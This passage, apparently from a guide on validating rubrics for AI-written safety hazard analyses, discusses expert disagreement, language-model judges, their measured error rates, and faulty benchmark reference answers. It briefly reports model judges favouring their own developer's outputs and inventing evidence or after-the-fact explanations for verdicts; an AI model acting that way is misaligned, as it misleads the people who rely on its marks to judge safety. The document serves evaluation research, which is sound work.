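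Khastgir and colleagues conclude that the rules reduced variation but need to leave less room for interpretation. The evidence for a reduction is weak because there were only three groups, and no comparison group worked without rules throughout. By the fourth round, the engineers had discussed the same hazards three times, which could have brought their views closer even without rules. Exposure had no written rules because the researchers expected everyone to choose E4, but the exposure ratings varied considerably.

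A larger exercise by VTT, a Finnish research centre, covered nine faults in mobile machinery such as loaders. For each fault, individuals and small groups rated the safety level that the machine's control system needed, from none to "e", the highest. Most faults received 19 ratings. For two of them, the ratings covered all six levels. Only 43 of the 169 ratings matched the level suggested in the machinery standards from which the faults came.

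The analysts had little time and usually no standards to consult, so these results probably overstate the disagreement in a full safety project. Unclear descriptions also seem to have contributed to the disagreement. VTT scored each description for readability and found a correlation of 0.90 with the number of analysts who matched the standard. That correlation is based on only nine cases, but a similar set of robot hazards gave 0.69. The relationship held for only one of the two rating methods VTT tested.

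For one of the machinery cases, a loss of steering, the standard suggests the highest safety level, but only two of the 19 answers gave that level. The description did not mention that the machine might be driving in traffic, so analysts who assumed an empty work site were in effect rating a different hazard from those who assumed a public road.

Concrete descriptions also seem to help experts agree in radiotherapy. In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, physicists from several institutions rated possible failures. Their ratings moved closer together after a meeting at which they rewrote vague descriptions of failures as specific scenarios. They also heard each other's opinions at the meeting, so the new wording may not be the only cause.

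### A bad rubric or an open question

To find out why two experts disagree, the designer can ask each which words in the response and the anchor led to the mark. If they interpret an anchor differently, as with "in bad weather" and the wet road, the designer should clarify it, have the affected responses marked again and test the new wording on responses that neither expert has seen. Splitting an overall judgement may also help, as it did for the experts in SciHazard.

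If the engineers made different assumptions about the traffic or the motor's torque, the task description needs revising instead. If the designer left that information out deliberately to see whether the model would ask for it, the designer should say so in the anchors.

Experts sometimes read everything the same way and still disagree. The mental health experts in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* disagreed systematically because they followed different clinical approaches, and they disagreed most on the items with the highest stakes. The pod's controllability class was a similarly open question, because the pod had no driver, steering wheel or pedals to base it on. A rule could make every analyst choose the same class, but that class might still be wrong.

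The choice between C2 and C3 for the steering hazard may also be an open question. If C3 is correct, response A scores 0.80 and the gate rejects response B. If C2 is correct, B has no accuracy errors and scores 1.00, while A scores 0.70 because it rated controllability one class too high. Averaging the experts' opinions would hide how much the result depends on this one judgement. The report should give both results and use the more cautious class, C3, for the gate until there is better evidence.

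In this case, engineers could collect that evidence by reproducing the steering fault in a simulator or on a closed track and counting how many drivers stay in their lane. ISO 26262 describes C2 as a situation in which at least 90 per cent of drivers can usually avoid the harm, and C3 as one in which fewer can. If 29 typical drivers took the test and all stayed in their lane, the engineers could be about 95 per cent confident that the true share is above 90 per cent under those conditions. Several failures would support C3, and the experts could then update the reference answer.

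## Scoring by a language model and checking the scorer

Few projects can have engineers mark every response. The expert-written rubrics in Physical-Engineering's Last Exam (PLE) contain 941 yes-or-no criteria, and Han and colleagues applied them to three runs from each of 86 combinations of model and harness. That makes about 240,000 verdicts, which would take an engineer roughly two years of full-time work at one minute each. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the verdicts instead. A model judge makes testing on this scale possible, but it makes mistakes, and evaluators have to measure them before relying on its marks.

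### What the judge receives and returns

To mark one criterion of the steering task, a judge needs the hazard description, the source documents, the reference answer, the response and the criterion, such as "The response rates controllability as C3". It doesn't need the name of the model that wrote the response. It returns a verdict, a short reason and a quotation from the response.

In *Beyond Omission*, Roy (2026) used a judge of this kind to mark 1,413 answers to practical requests in English and Bengali, such as what to do when computer files suddenly won't open. The judge returned a score, a reason, a quotation and a note for every criterion. Roy checked each output for skipped criteria, for scores that the scale didn't allow and for reasons that contradicted the score.

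The quotation makes a verdict quicker to check. Software can confirm that the quoted words appear in the response, and a person can then decide whether they support the verdict. If the verdict is that the response omitted something, there is nothing to quote. Even when there is a quotation, it doesn't always save much time. In the York system for checking risk assessments before surgery, Clegg and colleagues found that extracts from patient records were hard to match with the briefs they were meant to support.

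The scoring model's written reason for a verdict is weaker evidence. Rao and Callison-Burch require one for every verdict in their Autorubric software, but they warn that models make up these explanations after the fact and that reading them can't replace human review.

Autorubric also lets a judge answer "cannot assess" for a criterion. The designer decides in advance whether that criterion drops out of the total, scores zero, earns partial credit or counts as failed. Suppose controllability has a weight of 10, the other criteria have a combined weight of 10, and the response meets all of them. If the judge can't assess controllability, the response scores 1.00 when the criterion drops out and 0.50 when it scores zero. If the judge can't assess a gate, an engineer should decide whether the response passes it.

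Many judges also score differently depending on the order in which a scale's levels are listed. Autorubric shuffles the levels for each response and keeps each level's score with its description, so a bias toward the first option doesn't consistently raise or lower the scores.

Software should then apply the weights, caps and gates. The judge's instructions need checking even when a formula appears to exist. Clegg and colleagues report that a model described the York coverage score as the number of matched risks divided by the total number, but the prompt it had written for the judge did not include that formula.

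### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric

Autorubric makes a separate call for each criterion and each judge, so three judges and 20 criteria require 60 calls per response. This is meant to reduce the halo effect, but the evidence that it improves accuracy is mixed.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, compared five ways of instructing a judge, using four sets of material that experts had already marked: school essays, answers about biology techniques, records of AI agents ordering DNA, and models' responses to harmful requests. It measured the average gap between the judge's marks and the experts' as a share of the scale.

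The simplest method, a single call containing the whole rubric, did best overall. Splitting the rubric into weighted sub-criteria usually made the marks less accurate. On the harmful requests, for example, GPT-4.1's average error rose from 9.8 to 23.5 per cent of the scale. But a model had written those sub-criteria, and software had set their weights using artificial examples, so the result is weak evidence about criteria written by experts.

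The biology answers allow a fairer comparison, because experts had written a list of required items for each question:

| Judge | Average error with one call for the whole rubric | Average error with one call per item |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 14.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% |

Separate calls helped the three smaller models, perhaps because they struggled to follow many criteria at once. With only 48 answers, most of these differences could be due to chance. On the DNA orders, separate calls made all five judges less accurate.

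These judges are all old, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three newer ones both ways on nine human-marked datasets. Its main conclusions were the same either way, and reading the whole rubric at once cost 18 to 45 per cent less. A designer can therefore try both methods on an expert-marked sample and keep the more accurate one. With either method, the judge should return a separate verdict for every criterion.

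Dev and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1 did at least as well as small groups of non-experts on the essays and the biology answers, at less than a thousandth of the cost. For a hazard analysis, though, the scorer should be compared with certified engineers. Average error is also a poor measure of dangerous mistakes, because an error of 12 per cent on a scale from 0 to 4 could mean either that every mark is about half a level out or that 88 per cent of the marks are perfect and the rest give a 4 to a response that deserves a 0.

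### Checking the judge against experts

To check a judge, the designer needs responses that experts have marked independently and that were not used to write the judge's instructions. The judge's marks should be compared with the experts' separately for each criterion. When Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 artificial chatbot conversations, it matched the reference label for factual accuracy 87 per cent of the time, but only 38 to 58 per cent of the time on four graded scales. For response length, it matched 81 per cent of the labels but identified only 14 per cent of the responses labelled as too long. Its total scores were on average 0.17 too high on a scale from 0 to 1.

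Adding marked examples to the instructions can bring the scorer's verdicts closer to those of human graders. On the college chemistry answers, five examples raised the share of matching verdicts from 78.0 to 80.7 per cent. They corrected 54 verdicts but introduced 32 new errors, so the designer has to repeat the check after every such change.

Critical errors need a check of their own, and Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, provide a good model for one. Their benchmark tests how AI models that control robots respond to hazards, such as a blade pointing at the person who is about to take a knife. Two experts independently marked 400 responses and then settled their few differences. Five candidate judges marked the same responses with the same reference answers and criteria. These are the results for the 300 responses to single images:

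| Judge | Kappa with the experts | Share of failing responses that the judge passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.873 | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.826 | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.806 | 7.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.746 | 9.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.706 | 12.2% |

Before their discussion, the two experts had a kappa of 0.98 with each other, so even the best judge could not replace a second expert. GPT-5 passed seven of the 156 responses that the experts failed, and failed 12 of the 144 that they passed. With only seven false passes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 9 per cent. Cui and colleagues also report kappa for each part of the response. GPT-5's was 0.97 on clarifying questions but 0.89 on the proposed next action, which is the part a robot would carry out.

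For the steering task, software can compare the ASIL with the reference, so the judge's most important job is to find bad reasons. The designer should plant some to test the judge, because model judges missed most of the planted errors of principle in EngTrace. The test needs many planted errors to be convincing. If a judge catches all of 59, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that it catches at least 95 per cent of similar errors, though it may still miss subtler ones.

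### A judge that missed its safety threshold

Roy required in advance that the judge match a human reviewer on at least 90 per cent of the critical criteria and on every safety check. Most of the safety checks tested whether an answer made an important claim that contradicted the request or established knowledge. Both comparisons used sample answers written for the purpose.

| Test | Critical criteria matched | Safety checks matched |
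|---|---|---|
| First instructions, 30 samples | 97 of 98 | 25 of 30 |
| Revised instructions, 88 new samples | 182 of 183 | 95 of 99 |
| The same 88 samples after the reviewer marked the disputed ones again | 183 of 183 | 99 of 99 |

After the judge's first failure, an independent reviewer upheld the reference marks in all seven disputed verdicts. Each dispute came from a gap in the judge's instructions. For example, they didn't define which false claims were important, and the judge had treated a missing safeguard as an unsafe instruction. Roy rewrote the instructions, kept the thresholds and tested the judge on new samples.

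The judge still missed the safety threshold, with 95 matches out of 99. The reviewer then marked the eight disputed samples again, mixed with 12 undisputed ones, without knowing which were which. Six reference marks changed, all towards the judge's mark, and the judge passed.

The second marking was careful, and the reviewer gave the undisputed samples the same marks as before. But it could only correct errors that had caused a disagreement, so any mistake the reviewer and the judge shared would have remained. The 95 out of 99 is therefore the fairer estimate, and Roy reports it as the untouched result. Even 99 matches out of 99 would be consistent with an error rate of up to 3 per cent.

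A later check used 60 of the models' actual answers. The judge matched one reviewer on 98 per cent of the critical criteria, but on only 56 of the 60 checks for contradicted claims. Roy reviewed the four disagreements and classed two as the judge's errors. The judge did better on omissions, agreeing with the reviewer on whether an item was missing for 79 of 81 sampled critical items. It had a list of required items to check, unlike the eight judge designs that Fox and colleagues tested on clinical notes.

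### When models check models

Han and colleagues tested their PLE judge by having models repeat its work. They took all 1,159 runs by Claude Opus 5.5 that needed a model judge and had three models mark them again. The table compares the other two models with Claude Opus 5.5's second pass:

| Judge | Verdicts matched | Kappa | Change in the overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, second pass against first | 98.7% | 0.97 | None |
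| Claude Opus 5 | 95.8% | 0.90 | +2.1 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.5% | 0.90 | +0.9 points |

The first row shows that the judge is consistent. Even so, if verdicts changed independently of one another, scoring a 21-criterion rubric a second time would have about a one-in-four chance of changing at least one verdict, which matters most if the criterion is a gate.

All of these figures measure agreement among models, not agreement with engineers. Many PLE criteria are concrete, such as whether a memo states a particular subtotal, and engineers would probably agree with the judge on most of those. The re-grading can't confirm this, because the three models would also agree perfectly if they all accepted the same faulty justification for a cable size.

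The re-grading did show some favouritism. On the 44 expert-written tasks, all run in Claude Code, replacing Claude Opus 5.5 with Gemini 4 Argon as the judge raised Gemini's own score by 3.6 points and Claude's by only 1.3. The 2.3-point difference is the two judges' combined preference for their own work, and it doesn't show how much comes from each. Claude Opus 5.5 led Gemini 4 Argon by 7.4 points on the full benchmark, so this bias is too small to reverse that ranking. Claude's lead over GPT-6 Astra was only 2.3 points, and a comparison that close needs a judge from a developer with no model in the test.

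Models don't always agree this well. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash mark the reports of three AI research agents against 931 expert-written criteria. The judges ranked the agents in the same order, but their kappa was only 0.53. They gave OpenAI's agent average scores of 0.62 and 0.77, so with a pass mark of 0.70, the choice of judge would have determined whether it passed.

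### Different judges, the same mistakes

Designers often use a panel of judges, hoping each will catch what the others miss. A panel can decide by majority, require a unanimous verdict or flag a response if any judge objects. These rules work best when the judges make different mistakes.

Rao and Callison-Burch compared language models with two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, to test whether different judges make different mistakes. A decision model gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. The two kinds of judge work so differently that one might expect their mistakes to differ. The test covered 5,003 verdicts on material such as essays, conversations and chemistry answers.

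The researchers took the 12 errors that each decision model had made with most confidence on each of seven sets with graded scales. Three language models had judged the same 84 cases, which gives 252 verdicts to compare with each decision model:

| Decision model | Language-model verdicts that repeated its error | Share expected if the errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 242 of 252 (96.0%) | 50.3% |
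| Decider | 218 of 252 (86.5%) | 47.9% |

The correct mark may be debatable for some of these errors. Where several raters had marked the same case, they disagreed about 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. The raters may also have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. But the judges also repeated errors on cases where the raters were unanimous. On all seven sets, the judges agreed more closely with one another than with the human marks, which is a reason not to treat the PLE agreement figures as a measure of accuracy.

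Combining the judges improved accuracy only slightly, if at all. A panel's median verdict was never reliably more accurate than its best member's. Sending Jev's less confident verdicts to a language model improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers chose the confidence cut-off knowing the correct answers. None of the material came from engineering, so the overlap may be larger or smaller there.

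These results weaken one of the York safeguards, Clegg and colleagues' proposal to send critical verdicts to a person when the judges disagree. That would catch cases like the disputed controllability class but not a mistake that every judge makes, so an engineer also has to check some of the responses on which the judges agree.

### Judges of hazard analyses

Research on AI-written hazard analyses doesn't always include such checks. In *HARNESS*, Das, Wiggins and colleagues (2025) describe a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States that reads a plan for hazardous work, searches about 65,000 incident records and reports what might go wrong. They had GPT-4 mark 20 of its reports from 1 to 5. Accuracy averaged 5.0, so at least 19 of the 20 reports received full marks for it. Clarity and usefulness averaged 4.0, and completeness and specificity averaged 3.0.

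The perfect accuracy mark is too weak a basis for Das and colleagues' conclusion that searching real records prevents unsupported claims. GPT-4 compared each report with the work plan, which wouldn't show whether a past incident happened as the report described. The system uses GPT-4o, a model from the same developer, so self-preference is possible. In a separate test, answers produced with the system's chosen search model scored 75.3 per cent for agreement with reference answers. Although the task was different, this result is a reason to doubt a perfect mark. No expert marks confirm the ratings, and the researchers leave measuring accuracy and agreement with experts to future work.

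In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) compared their GPT-4o judge with a keyword search, but not with people. Their tool uses language models to carry out System-Theoretic Process Analysis, and they had it analyse its own design. The judge and the keyword search each checked the results against 29 principles, such as giving every safety constraint a measurable condition. Across 270 verdicts, the kappa between the two methods was 0.39.

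Either method can fail, so this figure doesn't show how often GPT-4o was wrong. A keyword search misses principles expressed in unexpected words and can match keywords in a passage about something else. A model judge can invent evidence, which Tetteh and colleagues give as one reason for the low agreement. For a group of 21 principles, the search found 12 to 14 in each of five sets of analyses, while the judge found from five to all 21. The researchers rely on the search and use the judge only as a cross-check. The search gives the same result every time, but no safety engineer has yet marked the analyses to show which method is more accurate.

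SAFARI has better evidence, because Wu and colleagues compared their judge with certified engineers. But their rank correlations don't show how often the judge accepted a description that the engineers would have rejected.

### What the judge's errors do to a safety figure

Suppose 5 per cent of a model's outputs are unsafe. The judge catches 80 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the safe ones. For 1,000 outputs, the expected numbers are:

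| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Safe | 47.5 | 902.5 | 950 |
| Total | 87.5 | 912.5 | 1,000 |

The judge flags 8.75 per cent of the outputs as unsafe, when the true figure is 5 per cent. More than half of the flags are false alarms. Although the judge flags too many outputs overall, it still passes ten unsafe outputs in the table, or 1 per cent of the total.

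If the designer knows both error rates, a simple formula recovers the true figure:

unsafe share = (reported share − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Here that is (0.0875 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 0.05. The correction applies to the total and can't identify the ten outputs.

Without the correction, models' rates of unsafe output look closer together than they are. If a second model produces unsafe outputs 2 per cent of the time, the same judge reports a rate of 6.5 per cent. The second model's true rate is 60 per cent lower than the first's, but its reported rate is only 26 per cent lower.

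The ranking can even reverse if the judge is worse at spotting one model's errors. Suppose a third model has an unsafe rate of 8 per cent but writes so persuasively that the judge catches only 40 per cent of its unsafe outputs. Its measured unsafe rate is then 7.8 per cent, so it appears safer than the first model. The designer therefore needs to measure the judge's error rates separately for each model, especially if one of them shares a developer with the judge.

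The error rates are also estimates. If the 80 per cent comes from 40 catches among 50 unsafe examples, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 67 and 89 per cent. With the reported share still at 8.75 per cent and the false-flag rate at 5 per cent, the judge could then be passing about five to 20 unsafe outputs in every 1,000 it scores. Experts would have to mark about 1,000 outputs to find 50 natural examples. Planted errors cost less, but they may be easier for the judge to detect.

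How much a second judge would help depends on whether it makes the same errors as the first. If it also caught 80 per cent of unsafe outputs and its errors were independent of the first judge's, the pair would miss only two of the 50. If it repeated nine of the first judge's ten misses, the pair would still miss nine, and the second judge might add many false alarms of its own.

An engineer can correct the false alarms by rereading the flagged outputs, but the ten unsafe outputs are among more than 900 passes. A random sample of 100 passes has about a two-in-three chance of including at least one of them. Sampling this way over several rounds of testing is enough to reveal a problem, but each sample misses most of the ten.

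### Undefined terms or measured error rates

Clegg and colleagues object to relying on some of these verdicts. Under one York instruction, the judge must decide whether the statements in a brief are "factually supported" by the evidence and "penalise" inaccuracies. The instruction doesn't define factual support or specify how large a penalty should be, when it applies or whether it should grow with the risk to the patient. The judge still produces a score, which counts for a fifth of the total. Clegg and colleagues argue that nobody can trace such a score back to its causes, so it can't support a claim that the system is safe.

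They question the value of these marks even if the judge gives them consistently. In one of their examples, a brief gives "low oxygen" instead of the measured saturation of 88 per cent and loses marks for being vague. The anaesthetist already knows what low oxygen means for the operation, so adding the number wouldn't make the patient safer. The lower score could still trigger an unnecessary review.

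The alternative is to treat the judge like a diagnostic test. Doctors can use a blood test without knowing every step of its chemistry, provided that someone has measured how often it is wrong. By that reasoning, people can use GPT-5 to judge whether a robot's next action is safe without knowing how it decides, because it passed 4.5 per cent of the responses that the experts failed and reviewers can plan around that rate.

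This answers part of the York argument. Some judgements of meaning will never reduce to a formula, and measured error rates are better evidence than the judge's own explanation of its score. But measuring an error rate requires a correct answer to compare with. If two engineers disagree about whether a rating is "factually supported", the judge's error rate depends on which of them the designer asks. Roy's first test shows how undefined terms can lead to errors in practice. The judge failed five of its 30 safety checks under instructions that didn't define what counts as an important false claim. With revised instructions, it failed four of 99. The samples were different, so the better wording may not account for all of the improvement.

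A measured rate also applies only to the conditions of the test. If the developer updates the judge, or the judge starts marking a new model or another type of hazard, the designer has to measure the rate again. The York objection about relevance still applies, because a judge can accurately mark a quality that has no effect on safety.

For the steering rubric, the designer can replace "factually supported" with narrower criteria, such as "Every torque figure matches one of the source documents", which software can check. The judge can mark the reasons, with its error rates measured against engineers' marks. An engineer can review every flag and a sample of the passes. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on whether a certified engineer also reviews every draft before anyone uses it.

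## Checking that the rubric and its reference answers measure the right thing

Engineers and a model judge can agree on a wrong mark because they all compare the response with the same reference answer, and that answer may be flawed. Even a correct mark is poor evidence of skill if the model being tested memorised the hazard from a published example. Designers therefore have to test the rubric and the reference answers as well as the scorers.

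### From a response to a decision

In the 1980s, the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of the scores, not to the test itself, and that it depends partly on the consequences of that use.

Michael Kane, another specialist in educational measurement, later turned this idea into a procedure. The designer writes out each inference between a person's performance and the final decision, then looks for evidence on each one, especially the most doubtful. The steering rubric needs three inferences:

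| Inference | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| From response to mark | "This response deserves 3 for accuracy" | A correct reference answer, agreement between engineers, known error rates for the model judge |
| From mark to skill on such tasks | "A model that averages 0.90 rates steering hazards well" | Enough varied hazards, criteria that cover the important errors, marks that don't depend on length or polish, no memorised answers |
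| From skill to decision | "Engineers can use this model's drafts if they review them" | Results from real use, the harm each error could do, the share of errors that reviewers catch |

Strong evidence for one inference can't make up for a gap in another. Having ten more engineers mark the answers would make the marks more consistent, but if every test hazard should be rated ASIL D, the highest level, the marks still can't show whether a model recognises a minor hazard.

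Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the company's own claims. When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests, so the claim is only as sound as those tests. The guide defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, rather than of a specific capability. By that definition, most of the steering rubric tests capability. The complex cases come closer to testing safety because they show what a model does when documents conflict or information is missing.

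Published benchmarks often leave out part of the argument. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and selected 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. A team of 29 experts then reviewed them:

- 78.2 per cent defined the quality they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.
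- 53.4 per cent gave some evidence that the benchmark measured that quality.
- 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
- Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks.

The 53.4 per cent is generous, because it includes papers whose authors merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. The reviewers' judgements also varied. When two of them coded the same 46 papers, their average agreement beyond chance was 0.52. The review doesn't cover benchmarks that companies released without peer review, or anything after 2024.

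### Coverage of the hazards

Content validity is the extent to which the tasks and criteria cover the important parts of a skill. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) illustrates it with the question of whether olympiad mathematics problems capture all the components of reasoning and nothing else.

For a hazard analysis, safety engineers who didn't write the rubric can list the ways a draft could lead to harm before they see the criteria. The designer then looks for a criterion and a test item for each entry. Applied to the steering rubric with marks from 0 to 4, this check finds some gaps:

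| How a draft could lead to harm | Where the rubric penalizes it | Test item needed |
|---|---|---|
| It rates the hazard too low | Accuracy and the gate | Hazards at every ASIL |
| It leaves out a driving situation | Nowhere | A task that asks for the situations instead of supplying one |
| It relies on a safeguard that may fail | Only if this leads to a wrong class | A description that mentions a torque limiter |
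| It rates the hazard too high | Accuracy | Hazards that deserve QM or ASIL A |

The last row matters because a model can always pass a gate for understated ratings by giving every hazard S3, E4, C3 and ASIL D. If the test contains only severe motorway faults, that model will also get full marks for accuracy. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, which covers a different subject, asks designers to count both harm and over-refusal as failures. The equivalent for hazard ratings is to count understated and overstated ratings separately, on a set with enough minor hazards to reveal a model that overrates everything.

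### Planting faults in a good response

Once the engineers agree on coverage, the designer can test whether the marks respond to real differences. The test starts with a response that deserves full marks and makes copies that each contain one fault. Scorers mark the copies among ordinary responses, without knowing which contain planted faults. These are the marks that the steering anchors should produce, with the original weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1:

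| Planted change | Accuracy | Reasoning | Complex cases | Structure | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| C2 and ASIL C, with a relevant argument | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.90 |
| C3 "because the crash would be fatal" | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Higher torque used, conflict not reported | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.85 |
| All field labels removed | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.90 |

Writing the copies already shows that two of the rubric's dimensions overlap. A response that gives the bad reason for C3 loses marks on both. To score 4 for complex cases, a response has to explain how controllability depends on the torque, and any such explanation is also a relevant reason for the controllability class. The designer can remove the overlap by changing the anchor for 4 to "gives the controllability class for each torque figure".

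Software that reads the ASIL from its labelled field will find nothing in the copy without labels, so the designer has to decide whether that response fails the gate or goes to an engineer.

After the marking, the designer counts how often each fault lowers the mark it should lower and how often it lowers the others. As in the test of a model judge, the designer needs many copies of any fault that matters for safety.

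The set should also include correct answers in an unusual order, in other units or in plain words, and these should keep full marks.

### Changing the length and style

Longer responses often get higher marks, but that alone doesn't prove a bias, since they may also contain better arguments. To test for bias, the designer has to change the length or style while keeping the content the same.

Response A, with marks of 4, 3, 3 and 1, is a good candidate for testing the effect of layout because it is one long paragraph with few labels. If the designer moves the same sentences into five labelled fields, the structure mark should rise to 4 and the total from 0.80 to 0.88. If the reasoning mark also rises, the scorer is rewarding the layout twice. Another version could add three true but irrelevant paragraphs about the history of power steering, which should not change any of the marks.

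An engineer should first confirm that the padded and original versions of each answer make the same claims, since a rewrite can drop a caveat. The designer then compares the marks pair by pair. For example, if padding raises the reasoning mark by an average of 0.4 across 20 pairs, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average runs from about 0.17 to 0.63. That bias could easily decide a comparison between two models whose reasoning marks differ by 0.3.

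Strict formats, by contrast, can make scores too low. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1 per cent of benchmarks required a structured output, which can itself be difficult for a model to produce. They suggest testing that skill separately, or allowing retries, so that a formatting problem isn't mistaken for a lack of knowledge.

### Four marks or one general impression

If one good impression of a response still raises its marks on every criterion (the halo effect), the steering rubric's four scores give little more information than an overall mark. Different average scores across the criteria don't rule out a halo effect. Models in SAFARI scored far higher for identifying the people at risk than for hazard logic, but the same responses could still have scored highest on both.

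Correlations give a first indication. If every pair of the four dimensions has a correlation of r, the largest share of the variation that a single underlying factor can explain is

(1 + 3r) ÷ 4

That share is 48 per cent when the correlation is 0.3 and 85 per cent when it is 0.8, where the four marks give mostly the same information.

High correlations between criteria can also reflect real ability, because a capable model may be good at both accuracy and reasoning. Mixing responses from a strong model and a weak one therefore raises the correlations, so the designer should also calculate them separately for each model.

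*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two requirements for a collection of scores. Measures of the same quality should agree, which is convergent validity, and measures of different qualities should agree less, which is discriminant validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these ideas to 56 benchmarks. They apply equally to the dimensions of one rubric. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a comparison that helps to separate a halo from a real relationship. It requires at least two scorers, as in these invented results for accuracy and reasoning:

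| Marks compared | Correlation with a strong halo | Correlation with a weak halo |
|---|---|---|
| Same dimension, different engineers | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Different dimensions, same engineer | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Different dimensions, different engineers | 0.45 | 0.45 |

With the strong halo, one engineer's accuracy mark predicts the same engineer's reasoning mark better than it predicts another engineer's accuracy mark. The 0.45 comes from the responses or from impressions that both engineers share, and the rise from 0.45 to 0.80 comes from each engineer's personal impression. Scorers can reduce this effect by marking one dimension for every response before starting the next, or by dividing the dimensions among themselves.

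The planted faults can detect a halo effect that the comparison misses because everyone shares it, such as a liking for polished reports. If removing the labels lowers the average accuracy mark, layout is affecting a mark that should depend only on the ratings.

### Faulty references in physics

All of these tests assume that the reference answer is correct. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined that assumption for six physics benchmarks. Low scores on some of these benchmarks suggested that the best models still struggled with advanced physics, which didn't match physicists' experience of using the models.

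On four of the benchmarks, the original grading had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol on 250 of 502 questions. Doctoral students in physics looked for the cause in each case. They attributed 143 (57.2 per cent) to a faulty question or reference answer, 95 (38.0 per cent) to the grader and 12 (4.8 per cent) to the model.

Some of the faults were simple. One question asked for an electron's time of flight but gave no distance or timing data. One reference answer gave a negative value for a ratio that can't be negative. The grading software gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference was √6P/18, which is the same quantity. Testing the software on a few correct answers written in different forms would have revealed this fault before anyone published a score.

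Experts excluded the faulty questions from these four benchmarks. For the other two, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, they repaired questions and references where they could. These are GPT-5.6 Sol's average scores before and after:

| Benchmark | Questions before | Score before | Questions after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 47.3% | 116 | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 61.0% | 49 | 87.2% |
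| CritPt | 70 | 32.3% | 54 | 87.5% |
| PHYBench | 100 | 26.5% | 87 | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 13.0% | 74 | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 83.0% | 82 | 92.1% |

The model's score on HLE-Physics, the physics part of a test called Humanity's Last Exam, rose from 47.3 per cent of 202 questions (about 96 correct answers) to 78.7 per cent of 116 (about 91). The score rose because 86 faulty questions were removed from the total, not because more answers were marked correct. CMT-Benchmark is better evidence that the reference answers had lowered the model's score, because experts kept 49 of its 50 questions and the number of correct answers rose from about 31 to 43.

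CritPt shows that extensive expert review doesn't guarantee sound questions. According to Epoch AI, its challenges received an average of more than 40 hours of expert review each, yet the auditors found faults in 21 of the 56 they checked. They didn't have the official reference solutions, so they derived their own. Even before they repaired any questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6 per cent against the new references. Each problem had only one reviewer, who could use AI tools, so there is some risk that a reference and the model share a mistake.

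The share of failures due to the model is also uncertain. Two reviewers independently examined 196 of the 250 rejections and agreed on the cause of 140. Of the 56 disagreements, 22 were about whether the model had made the error, which is more than the 12 model errors in the final count. The reviewers could see a preliminary review written by an AI system, which may have influenced both in the same direction. Nobody audited the answers accepted in the four benchmarks, and some of those answers may have matched a faulty reference.

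A smaller test had a similar outcome. Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bengaluru, and a colleague collected unpublished research problems that take a leading specialist about a day. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90 per cent of them, according to Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026). 果壳's *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) reports that when the researchers showed Astra the human solutions to find out where it had gone wrong, it responded that these were wrong. It identified subtle errors in several solutions, and after the researchers rechecked them, its score rose to 49 out of 50.

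Correct reference answers justify the marks on well-defined questions, but a high score on those questions is weak evidence of how well a model would handle open problems or a research project. Ansari and colleagues also gave AI agents several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents did not fully solve any. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026), an account by one of the study's core contributors, describes models that drift and forget earlier work during a research project.

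### What carries over to engineering

One CritPt question didn't specify which of two common conventions it used for a magnetic system, and the two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four. Missing assumptions are just as harmful in a hazard analysis. The machinery analysts in the VTT exercise had to rate a loss of steering without knowing whether the machine drove in traffic.

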